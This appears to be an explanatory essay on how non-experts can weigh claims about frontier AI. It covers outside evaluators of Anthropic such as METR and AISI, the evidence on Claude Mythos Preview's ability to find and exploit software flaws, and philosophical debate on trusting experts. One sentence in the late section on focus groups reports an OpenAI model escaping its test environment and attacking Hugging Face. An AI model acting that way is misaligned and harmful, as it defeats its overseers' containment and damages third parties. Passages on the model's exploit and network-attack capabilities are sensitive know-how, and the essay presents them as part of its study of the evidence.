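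Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that rivals could use it to speed up their own work. A company would want to keep such details from its rivals whether it was altruistic and afraid of a race or selfish and trying to win one, so a reader learns almost nothing about Anthropic's motives from this defense.

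An earlier arrangement offers a partial remedy. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts of its report and let METR comment on the redactions. The public still didn't see the evidence, but an outside evaluator had compared the two drafts. METR admitted at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

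The assessment is also less independent in its choice of tests than it first appears. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but it analysed scores that Anthropic had produced. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. If Anthropic's tests overstate what its newest models can do, METR's figure probably does too. METR also used other evidence, some of it weak. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence, since people can do 12 times as many experiments and still wait weeks for a training run.

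### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab should give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

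Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what outside evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It requires evaluators to have expertise, particularly in how tests can go wrong. It also requires them to be independent, which it takes to mean that they own no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff got company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, which is an improvement on the terms of the October review.

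The condition about operational dependence is hard to take literally. People who examine Anthropic's data in its office, on its laptops, depend on it for most of what they need to do the work, though not for their salaries. Accenture is far too big to need Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. A reader should therefore give more weight to Accenture's criticism than to its praise.

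### The case against embedded evaluators

Gyges (2026) wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, in response to Amodei's proposal, and answers "No" to the question in its title. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at any time.

Much of the evidence on independence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

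The objection to these social ties is fair, and money doesn't fix the problem. People find it hard to write that their friends have been careless. But the ties are hard to avoid, because the few people who know how to assess a frontier model have mostly worked or socialized with those who build them. Independence rules as strict as those for accountants might leave nobody to do the work. Even so, a novice should expect METR to be somewhat slower than a stranger to conclude that Anthropic's staff are fooling themselves.

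Six people can't follow everything in a company of thousands, so they have to choose where to look. A reader therefore learns more when they report a problem than when they report finding none.

Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. Even legal powers don't guarantee tough supervision. David Beim's 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks.

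So if "check" means someone who can stop Anthropic, Gyges is right. METR once said much the same about itself when it asked people not to call its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude audits or meaningful oversight. But Gyges also says the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, which is harder to reconcile with what METR published in October and November. A company trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to choose an evaluator that went on to publish the gap between its private and public estimates. Even an evaluator with no power can give readers of a risk report the information they want.

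Someone inside the company could act on that information. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust may ask for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so. The August report does include Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so that review is far from independent.

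### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute does better on some of the six questions. Taxpayers fund it, and it is part of the British government's science and technology department. It grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It designs many of its own tests, including the hacking exercises it ran on Mythos Preview. Its staff can also handle secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, which a charity in California generally can't.

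But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or to stop a release. Companies give it access voluntarily and could withdraw it. AISI is also part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025, on the day ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name, they also announced an agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services. Being part of government therefore doesn't make AISI neutral. It, too, has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though this doesn't mean that anyone puts pressure on its testers.

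Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. AISI and METR currently lack these powers but have more experience of testing such models, and METR gives technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office.

### What financial auditors have that AI evaluators lack

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, so accountants do worse than METR on the first question. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in one of the biggest frauds in American history.

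Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge to be replaced after five years. It forbids a company's officers to mislead the auditor. It also created a board that inspects the auditors' work and can punish them. Most of this protects the auditor from the client. AI evaluators have no similar protections, although California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover some lies to an evaluator.

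*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), proposes something similar for AI. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and still take much of the company's information on trust. At higher levels, they have more access, work for longer and rely less on the company's word. The highest level requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for the industry and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

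By this standard METR's November assessment ranks near the bottom, despite its unusual access. It lasted 11 weeks and relied on records that Anthropic supplied. The levels help a novice judge whether an outside check would have caught a company that was lying. Probably none of the reviews METR published about Anthropic in 2026 would have, unless the lie was clumsy or an employee revealed it. These reviews are much better at catching honest mistakes and wishful thinking, which may well be the more common problem.

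### Who vouches for the evaluator?

A novice who can't judge Anthropic's risk report can't judge METR's review of it either. Someone could evaluate METR, but then the novice would need a reason to trust that person, and so on without end. Goldman's list of evidence includes appraisals by other experts, each of which raises the same problem.

Cotra's proposal to publish the evidence would stop the regress where publication is possible. Publication mostly wasn't possible in METR's November assessment, because Anthropic had removed the evidence that outside scientists would have needed most.

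Several evaluators can make up for some of this if they are likely to go wrong for different reasons. METR, AISI and a commercial auditor get their money from different sources, and a company would find it harder to win over all three than just one. But they aren't fully independent, because METR is a partner of AISI and all three may see only what the company shows them. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one evaluator's opinion, though weaker than three independent opinions would be.

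A novice can more easily observe whether an evaluator is willing to contradict its host. Suppose an evaluator who wants to be invited back endorses 95 percent of a company's sound claims and 60 percent of its unsound ones. If a reader starts out 70 percent confident in a claim, that confidence should rise only to 79 percent when the evaluator endorses it, but fall to 23 percent when the evaluator rejects it. The endorsement is weak evidence and the rejection strong evidence because the evaluator depends on the company.

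A little criticism can help an evaluator's reputation without harming the company. In each of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticized the argument or the evidence and then agreed that the risk was low. We would expect this from an honest evaluator looking at models that weren't yet very dangerous, but also from one reluctant to offend the company. Criticisms specific enough for the company to contest, such as the miscounted survey answer or the figure of 1.97, help to tell the two apart better than a vague call for "more rigour", which METR could have made without risk.

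The regress is less of a problem in accounting because frauds tend to come out when the money runs out, and everyone can then see which auditor approved the accounts. METR's verdict that a risk was low may never be tested this way, since a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in twenty. Its estimate of Anthropic's speed is easier to check, because once the company releases its newer models, other researchers can measure them and see whether the faster trend was real. If it wasn't, readers should trust METR less the next time it asks them to rely on evidence they can't see.

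## A claim followed from announcement to evidence: Claude Mythos Preview

In the eight months since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders have had time to check much of what the company claimed. The evidence came in stages, and at each stage a non-expert could have formed a reasonable view without knowing what later evidence would show.

### April 7: finding flaws and exploiting them

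Anthropic claimed that the model was very good at both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, two skills that are easy to confuse. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a weakness in a program. Exploiting it means building an attack that uses the weakness, for instance to take over the computer running the program. Many people who can find a weakness can't exploit it.

Carlini and colleagues reported that the model found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical, the top two levels of severity. Their instructions were essentially a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

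Carlini and colleagues also compared how well Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, could exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to a footnote, the test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these attacks wouldn't have worked as they stood against an ordinary user. In several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it failed to exploit any of them. It did build attacks that gave someone with an ordinary account full control of a Linux machine.

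Anthropic withheld the model and nearly all the details of the flaws. It did publish a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

The estimated number of serious flaws was the weakest part of the announcement. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. From this, Carlini and colleagues projected more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones, if the pattern held. But they said they sent the most severe-looking findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and agreement might well be lower for the rest.

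A non-expert could still be nearly certain that the model had found some real and serious flaws, because a few of the examples were already public and fixed. One, in the FreeBSD operating system, gave an attacker complete control of a server, and FreeBSD's developers don't work for Anthropic. The claim that the model could exploit flaws was probably also true, since Anthropic gave specific numbers and admitted failures. But "thousands" was a projection from a small sample that favored the model.

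### The first objections

Aisle, which sells a rival system for finding flaws, responded within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving the faulty piece of FreeBSD code to eight cheap models, most of which anyone can download. All eight spotted the flaw. According to NewsX, LeCun's dismissive reply to Aisle came on April 9.

All eight models found the flaw, but Fort had told them where to look. He acknowledged that his tests didn't show cheap models could find it by themselves in a whole operating system. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Anthropic's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and Aisle's to finding a needle beside two pieces of straw. Only one of the eight models fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

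Another reader asked how the models would assess the FreeBSD code after it had been repaired. Fort tested this by showing six models both versions three times each, and published the results on April 9. The models reported a flaw in the faulty code all 18 times and in the repaired code 12 times out of 18. The likelihood ratio was therefore only 1.5, meaning a warning was 1.5 times as likely for the faulty code as for the repaired code. If one piece of code in a thousand had a serious flaw, and the models raised false alarms at the same rate, scanning a thousand pieces would produce one real warning and about 666 false ones.

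That estimate somewhat understates how well the cheap models perform. Repaired code looks a lot like faulty code, so the models might raise fewer false alarms on other code. One of the six got every answer right, and Aisle's full system has further steps for catching mistakes. Aisle also said its system had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic finished scanning it. If so, a system built on other models found flaws that Mythos Preview had missed.

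Fort's criticism was narrower than LeCun's. He wrote that "the kind of results Anthropic describes are real" and that a model like Mythos stood apart in the more creative steps of building an attack. The Decoder noted that a second sceptical report had also left open the possibility that Mythos was better at exploiting flaws. By the end of the first week, a non-expert had good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was the only model that could find such flaws, but very little reason to doubt that it was unusually good at exploiting them.

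### AISI's tests

Later in April, the UK AI Security Institute published its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any tasks at that level before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than on that equipment.

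The simulated networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. A bank's customers would mostly want to know whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10. The older version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had each finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. There was confusion that spring about whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5, partly because people who saw no difference were often looking at results for the older version.

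However, ten attempts is a small number. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of those successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. The comparison with GPT-5.5 has the same weakness.

These results should have made a non-expert considerably more confident that the model could carry out attacks, but they had almost no bearing on whether the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported were real.

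### Anthropic's own count

Anthropic addressed that question on May 22 in an update on Project Glasswing, its program for giving defenders early access to the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

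Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 findings, all of which the model had called serious. They found that 90.6 percent were valid and confirmed 62.4 percent as high or critical, so about 28 percent were real but less serious and 9 percent were wrong. That is impressive for an automated search, but much less so than the 89 percent agreement in April. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because they measure different things, but a reader who remembered the April figure would have been right to lower their estimate of how well the model judged severity.

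Six outside security firms did most of the assessing, and Anthropic did a small part. Anthropic calls the firms independent, but it didn't name them in the update, and it had said in April that it was hiring contractors for this work. The firms had less reason to please Anthropic than its own staff did, but more than someone with no ties to the company would. Anthropic then projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws by assuming that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones.

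Some of the evidence came from companies using the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, but it may have searched much harder the second time.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, provides the best evidence so far on exploitation. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd had built a benchmark called ExploitBench from 41 repaired flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so in any case under the same conditions, though one succeeded in two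 cases when it used its developer's own software.

Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench itself and had supported the benchmark's development. But a program scored the attacks by checking whether they worked, and the benchmark's creators verified the results. Mythos Preview carried out an attack method that one of the creators, Seunghyun Lee, had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Lee's surprise is good evidence because Lee knew beforehand how hard the task was.

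### One low-severity flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for moving data over the internet that has more than twenty billion installations. Anthropic's program offered him access to Mythos Preview, but the access never came through, so someone else ran the model on curl's code and sent him a report on May 6. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

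Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had, but he added that this was only one project and that the model might do much better on others.

He is an unusually good witness. He can judge flaws in curl better than almost anyone, he had the report, and he has no obvious stake in whether Anthropic succeeds. He also praises AI tools in general, so he wasn't dismissing them as a whole. But curl was a very hard test, because other AI tools, including Aisle's, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous 8 to 10 months, and those fixes had presumably removed the easier bugs.

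This excuse has its limits, because curl still had flaws to find. Within weeks, Stenberg reported that curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, as outside researchers sent in a flood of AI-assisted reports. A single scan with Mythos Preview had apparently missed most of them. The comparison is uneven, since many people had worked for weeks to find those flaws. Still, the case is moderate evidence against a great leap in finding flaws. It provides little evidence about exploiting them, which nobody had asked the model to do.

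### June: Schneier and Epoch AI

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, complained that there was "something fishy about the data", that maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) had repaired almost none of the flaws, and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. He also wrote that it "is just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

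His complaint about the missing data was fair, but his denial went too far. One of his readers pointed out that he couldn't know it was true without that data. A non-expert could have followed that exchange without understanding code. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that many had received the reports only recently, some patch software without announcing it, and several had asked it to slow down.

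Three days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence, combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have been expected around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Because the intervals overlap, the evidence that Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend is stronger than the evidence that it has a large lead over GPT-5.5.

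Epoch AI didn't run new tests, and many of the scores in its review came from AI companies, so the review shouldn't count as separate confirmation of each score. But it also used results from AISI, university researchers and security firms, who are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

Epoch AI couldn't reach a clear answer about the model's ability to find flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million worth of free use of its models, so people were searching much harder, and nobody can tell from the increase alone whether the model was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought its real advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws mattered.

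### September to November: counting the fixes

The next evidence cast doubt on the second of those advantages. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found. Among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but the gap is large and in the same direction as the fall in Anthropic's own figures between April and May.

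Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to worry about. The company's business benefits from the message that most of Anthropic's findings don't matter much. But this commercial interest matters less than usual because he was mostly counting entries that anyone can look up.

His interpretation needs more care than his counts. By September Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Those 202 are 0.8 percent of all the findings, but maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. They had fixed about 9 percent of the findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Even that rate depends at least as much on how busy the maintainers are as on whether the flaws are real.

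Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of its reviewed findings were valid, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. But the withdrawn findings made up 9 percent of the ledger, about what we would expect from Anthropic's figure. This supports the figure only weakly, since most of the listed flaws were still unresolved.

He had better evidence for his point that Anthropic's numbers didn't agree with each other. Its dashboard listed 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as its ledger. The numbers still disagreed in November, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* counted 217 fixes in the ledger, out of 37,966 findings. Garrity had separately tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low. At the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says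 It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's latest count as 629 patched out of 5,087 in open-source projects. A non-expert can't tell which number is right, but can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's record-keeping was poor.

The November ledger also listed more than 1,600 duplicates, up from 2 in September. Garrity thinks other people found many of these flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting in a queue. If he is right, the flaws were real, but finding them didn't require Mythos Preview. Only two of the 442 vulnerabilities he tracked had been used in real attacks. This is mildly reassuring about the harm so far, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do, since Anthropic had reported these flaws so that people could fix them.

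By then Anthropic had admitted that it couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October the company had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, of which its reviewers had manually examined only about 6,000. Anthropic launched a service that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them.

Curl signed up, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes receiving 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's service on November 5. His team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards. A critic could cite the 11 percent that were confirmed vulnerabilities, and a defender the 91 percent that were real problems. Both figures are correct, and the disagreement would be over what counts as a vulnerability, a standard curl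 had recently raised. The service had also rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so it hadn't exaggerated their seriousness much. Stenberg doesn't know which model the service used, so this is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview.

### What held up by December

| Claim | Where it stood | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds real, serious flaws in important software | Borne out | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 high or critical flaws by May |
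| It is much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws | Borne out | ExploitBench and Epoch AI's index |
| It is much better than earlier models at finding flaws | Unsettled | More flaws found, but far more money spent; one low-severity flaw in curl |
| Experts nearly always agree with its severity ratings | Overstated | Reviewers' ratings in May, maintainers' ratings in September |
| It can attack a whole network without help | Borne out for small, undefended networks only | AISI's simulations |
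| People with no security training can build attacks with it | Unchecked | Anthropic's account of its own engineers |

The last claim may matter most to the public, but it has the least evidence behind it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Engineers at a frontier lab are not typical amateurs. A proper test would be a controlled trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran for biology.

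The claim that the model could find and exploit flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser" is also only partly settled. Mozilla's fixes and the Chrome benchmark make the browser part quite believable, but neither AISI nor Epoch AI tested whether the claim holds for every major system and browser. Readers can check whether Anthropic met its own deadlines for publishing the secret documents it had committed to in April.

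Most of the thousands of findings also remain unchecked. Anthropic's reviewers had examined about a fifth of them by October, and the total has grown since.

### Which cues worked, and when

The most useful evidence in the first week came from Aisle. The company would have gained by calling the results fake, but Fort correctly wrote that they were real and that Mythos stood out at exploitation. His test of the repaired code also went against Aisle's interest, and it gave readers a reason not to make too much of the eight-out-of-eight result.

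Considering Anthropic's interests also helped readers judge part of the claim. The argument that fear sells gave them good reason to doubt the scale of what Anthropic announced, and the severity ratings did turn out to be too high. But readers who used the same argument to reject the whole announcement got the most important part wrong.

LeCun's standing in machine learning made his dismissal famous but was no help in judging whether it was right, and the results on exploitation went against it. He doesn't seem to have been motivated by simple hostility to Anthropic. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that in June he attacked the US government for blocking foreigners' access to the company's models.

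Other cues took longer. AISI's independent test arrived within weeks, but it covered attacks and not the list of flaws. The maintainers who had to deal with that list were best placed to judge it, but they were busy, so their views emerged slowly. Stenberg gave his verdict in May, and nobody outside Anthropic could compare large numbers of maintainers' severity ratings with Claude's until September. A hospital deciding in April whether to hurry its software updates had neither his verdict nor that comparison, but the evidence about exploitation was already strong enough to justify such a small precaution.

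## Whether non-experts can use these cues at all

A hospital manager who followed the Mythos story in April had to weigh Aisle's motives, Anthropic's severity figures and LeCun's reputation, probably without being able to read code. Neil Levy thinks people in this position can't weigh such things reliably. If he is right, working carefully through Goldman's cues helps a novice much less than it seems to.

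### Levy's argument

Levy agrees that Goldman's cues are the right ones and that people already use them. He denies that they can give a novice good grounds for trusting one expert over another, which is what Goldman wanted from them. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. When experts keep disagreeing, applying any of the cues well takes knowledge of their field.
2. Novices don't have that knowledge.
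3. So a novice who uses the cues to pick a winner is ruling on a question in somebody else's field.
4. Rulings of that kind are unreliable, even when experts from another field make them.
5. So the cues can't create well-founded trust. They can only extend the trust a novice already has to new people and new claims.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, and Levy's best case for that premise is independence. All scientists rely on work they can't check. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and would doubt a hypothesis of her own that conflicted with it. Some of this dependence is healthy and some is herding, and the healthy amount differs from field to field, so an outsider who sees experts agreeing can't easily tell whether they are herding. Interests are also hard to judge from outside. The tobacco industry funded research that highlighted real but very rare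 causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why that funding was corrupting when government research grants were not.

The third and fourth premises rest on a comparison between non-experts and experts working outside their own field. Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for an expert settling a question in another field by assessing the evidence personally, as when a specialist in viral evolution decides whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Trespassers are usually less reliable than people who work in the field. Levy argues that if trained scientists go wrong this way, non-experts will do no better.

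That leaves non-experts to trust the experts whom their trusted sources endorse. People who trust the big universities will trust their professors, and people who trust a television channel will trust the guests it introduces as experts. Levy says that viewers of Fox News and readers of the New York Times both respond rationally to such introductions, and that hardly anyone in either audience has checked a credential. Those who hold false beliefs about the climate started from unreliable sources. Telling them to check more carefully wouldn't help, because they would check with the sources they already trust.

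### Where Levy is right

Some of the judgments in earlier sections need an expert. A novice can see that METR based its estimate of Anthropic's progress partly on Anthropic's own test scores, but judging how much that could shift the estimate requires knowing the tests.

Levy also argues that disputes don't last when track records are easy to read: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now." This fits the long argument over whether AI will cause a catastrophe. There are prizewinners on both sides, each camp can accuse the other of bias, and the events that would settle it haven't happened. The argument has lasted because these cues don't settle it, so a novice won't settle it by looking up one more person's credentials.

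Levy's later work is a little less strict. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley define a trespasser as anyone who lacks expertise in a subject but gives an opinion on it based on their own assessment of the evidence. They argue that relevant skills and evidence excuse trespassing more often than philosophers have recognized, but that the trespasser must also have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. For a reader of the Glasswing figures, that could mean letting the maintainers judge how severe each flaw is, and checking only whether Anthropic's totals are consistent with each other.

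### Where the argument goes too far

The first premise is false for some useful cues. A reader doesn't need to know anything about AI to learn that Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review, or to check whether the company publishes a promised document by its deadline. The reader does still have to trust METR to describe the review's terms honestly, as Levy could point out, but METR and Anthropic have different interests, neither disputes the terms, and a false description would be easy to expose. So the reader can use a fact that nobody disputes to help judge a widely disputed claim, which seems a real gain.

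Levy's slogan has a problem familiar from an old joke about an economist, who refuses to pick up a banknote from the pavement because, if it were real, someone would have taken it already. That is reasonable if the note has been lying on a busy street all day, but not if it has just fallen. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that easy cues settle 80 out of every 100 disputes within a year. A philosopher who studies the 20 that are left will find the easy cues useless in all of them. A reader who meets one of the hundred on its first day still has an 80 percent chance that they will work. Most claims about a new model's abilities are at that early stage. (Some of the cues take months to arrive, though, as the maintainers' severity ratings did.)

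People can also go years without using a helpful cue. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, by the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), recounts a case from the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the antiviral drug AZT, and cited "a huge volume of scientific literature" on its dangers. Such papers existed, but Collins argues that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that they were outdated and had become very rare, and that one leading critic had claimed nobody had ever proved that HIV exists.

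The case also partly supports Levy, since Mbeki was a novice who read the literature and reached the wrong conclusion. He needed to know how to interpret the dates, the journals' standing and the critics' reputations. Collins calls this a kind of expertise about how science is organized. Levy doubts that novices have it, but it is far easier to learn than medicine and applies to more than one field.

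Levy asks whether novices can use the cues to decide which expert to believe. Most readers face an easier task, because a reader who holds beliefs in degrees only has to do somewhat better than chance. Suppose a novice reads a cue correctly 60 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A favourable reading then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and should raise a reader's probability that the claim is true from 20 percent to 27 percent. That wouldn't settle a debate, but it would justify a precaution worth taking at any probability above 25 percent.

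This reply fails if novices do worse than chance. If skilled speakers can fake a cue so well that novices read it correctly only 40 percent of the time, a favourable reading should lower a novice's confidence to 14 percent, and a novice who becomes more confident instead would have done better to ignore the cue. Levy has good reason to worry about this, because people who want to mislead the public study what the public finds convincing. A fluent rebuttal is much easier to fake than the terms of an evaluator's contract, so it warrants more caution.

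### Anderson's diagnosis

Anderson also thinks that the public often judges experts badly, but she blames people's circumstances rather than their abilities. She expects very little effort from the public, so the information must be among the first few results of "a simple Google search" or a prominent link away. Information about climate science met that standard, yet the share of Americans who told Gallup that claims about global warming were exaggerated rose from 30 percent in 2006 to 48 percent in 2010.

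She gives three reasons for the gap. The first is poor media coverage. One analysis found that nearly 60 percent of climate articles in the New York Times and Washington Post suggested that climate change or its causes were uncertain, compared with 9 percent in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. Reporters often quoted a critic to be fair, however weak the critic's evidence. Reporters covering AI do something similar when they pair Anthropic's account of a model with a famous scientist's dismissal, without mentioning that the scientist has never used the model.

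Americans with different politics also increasingly live apart, and groups whose members agree tend to become more extreme. In 1998, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats believed global warming was happening. Ten years later, 41 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats did.

The third reason is identity. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed climate experts. When an expert called global warming a high risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communal values agreed that the expert was trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same expert called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. Many people seem to have judged the expert's credentials by the expert's conclusion.

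Levy could cite this experiment too, since it shows people trusting whoever fits what they already believe. Anderson's remedy is more conversation across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information. Levy instead wants institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognize, much as trade associations and stock exchanges once helped buyers deal with sellers they didn't know.

Party identity may not yet be distorting people's judgments about AI very much. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women who reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August. One story in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. The groups were small and the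 messages were designed to persuade, so the results are weak evidence about the country as a whole and no evidence about whether the warnings are true. The agreement also may not last, since the parties agreed about global warming in 1998 but later split.

Anderson's optimism about searching is less justified, because a search can't find private evidence, such as what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. A diligent reader can still look up METR's terms of work, LeCun's prizes and the date of an old prediction, and so judge a company's honesty and how it responds to criticism.

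### What people do with a disclosed interest

Learning about an expert's conflict of interest doesn't help people much unless they adjust for it by about the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people do this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* and found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can leave listeners worse off.

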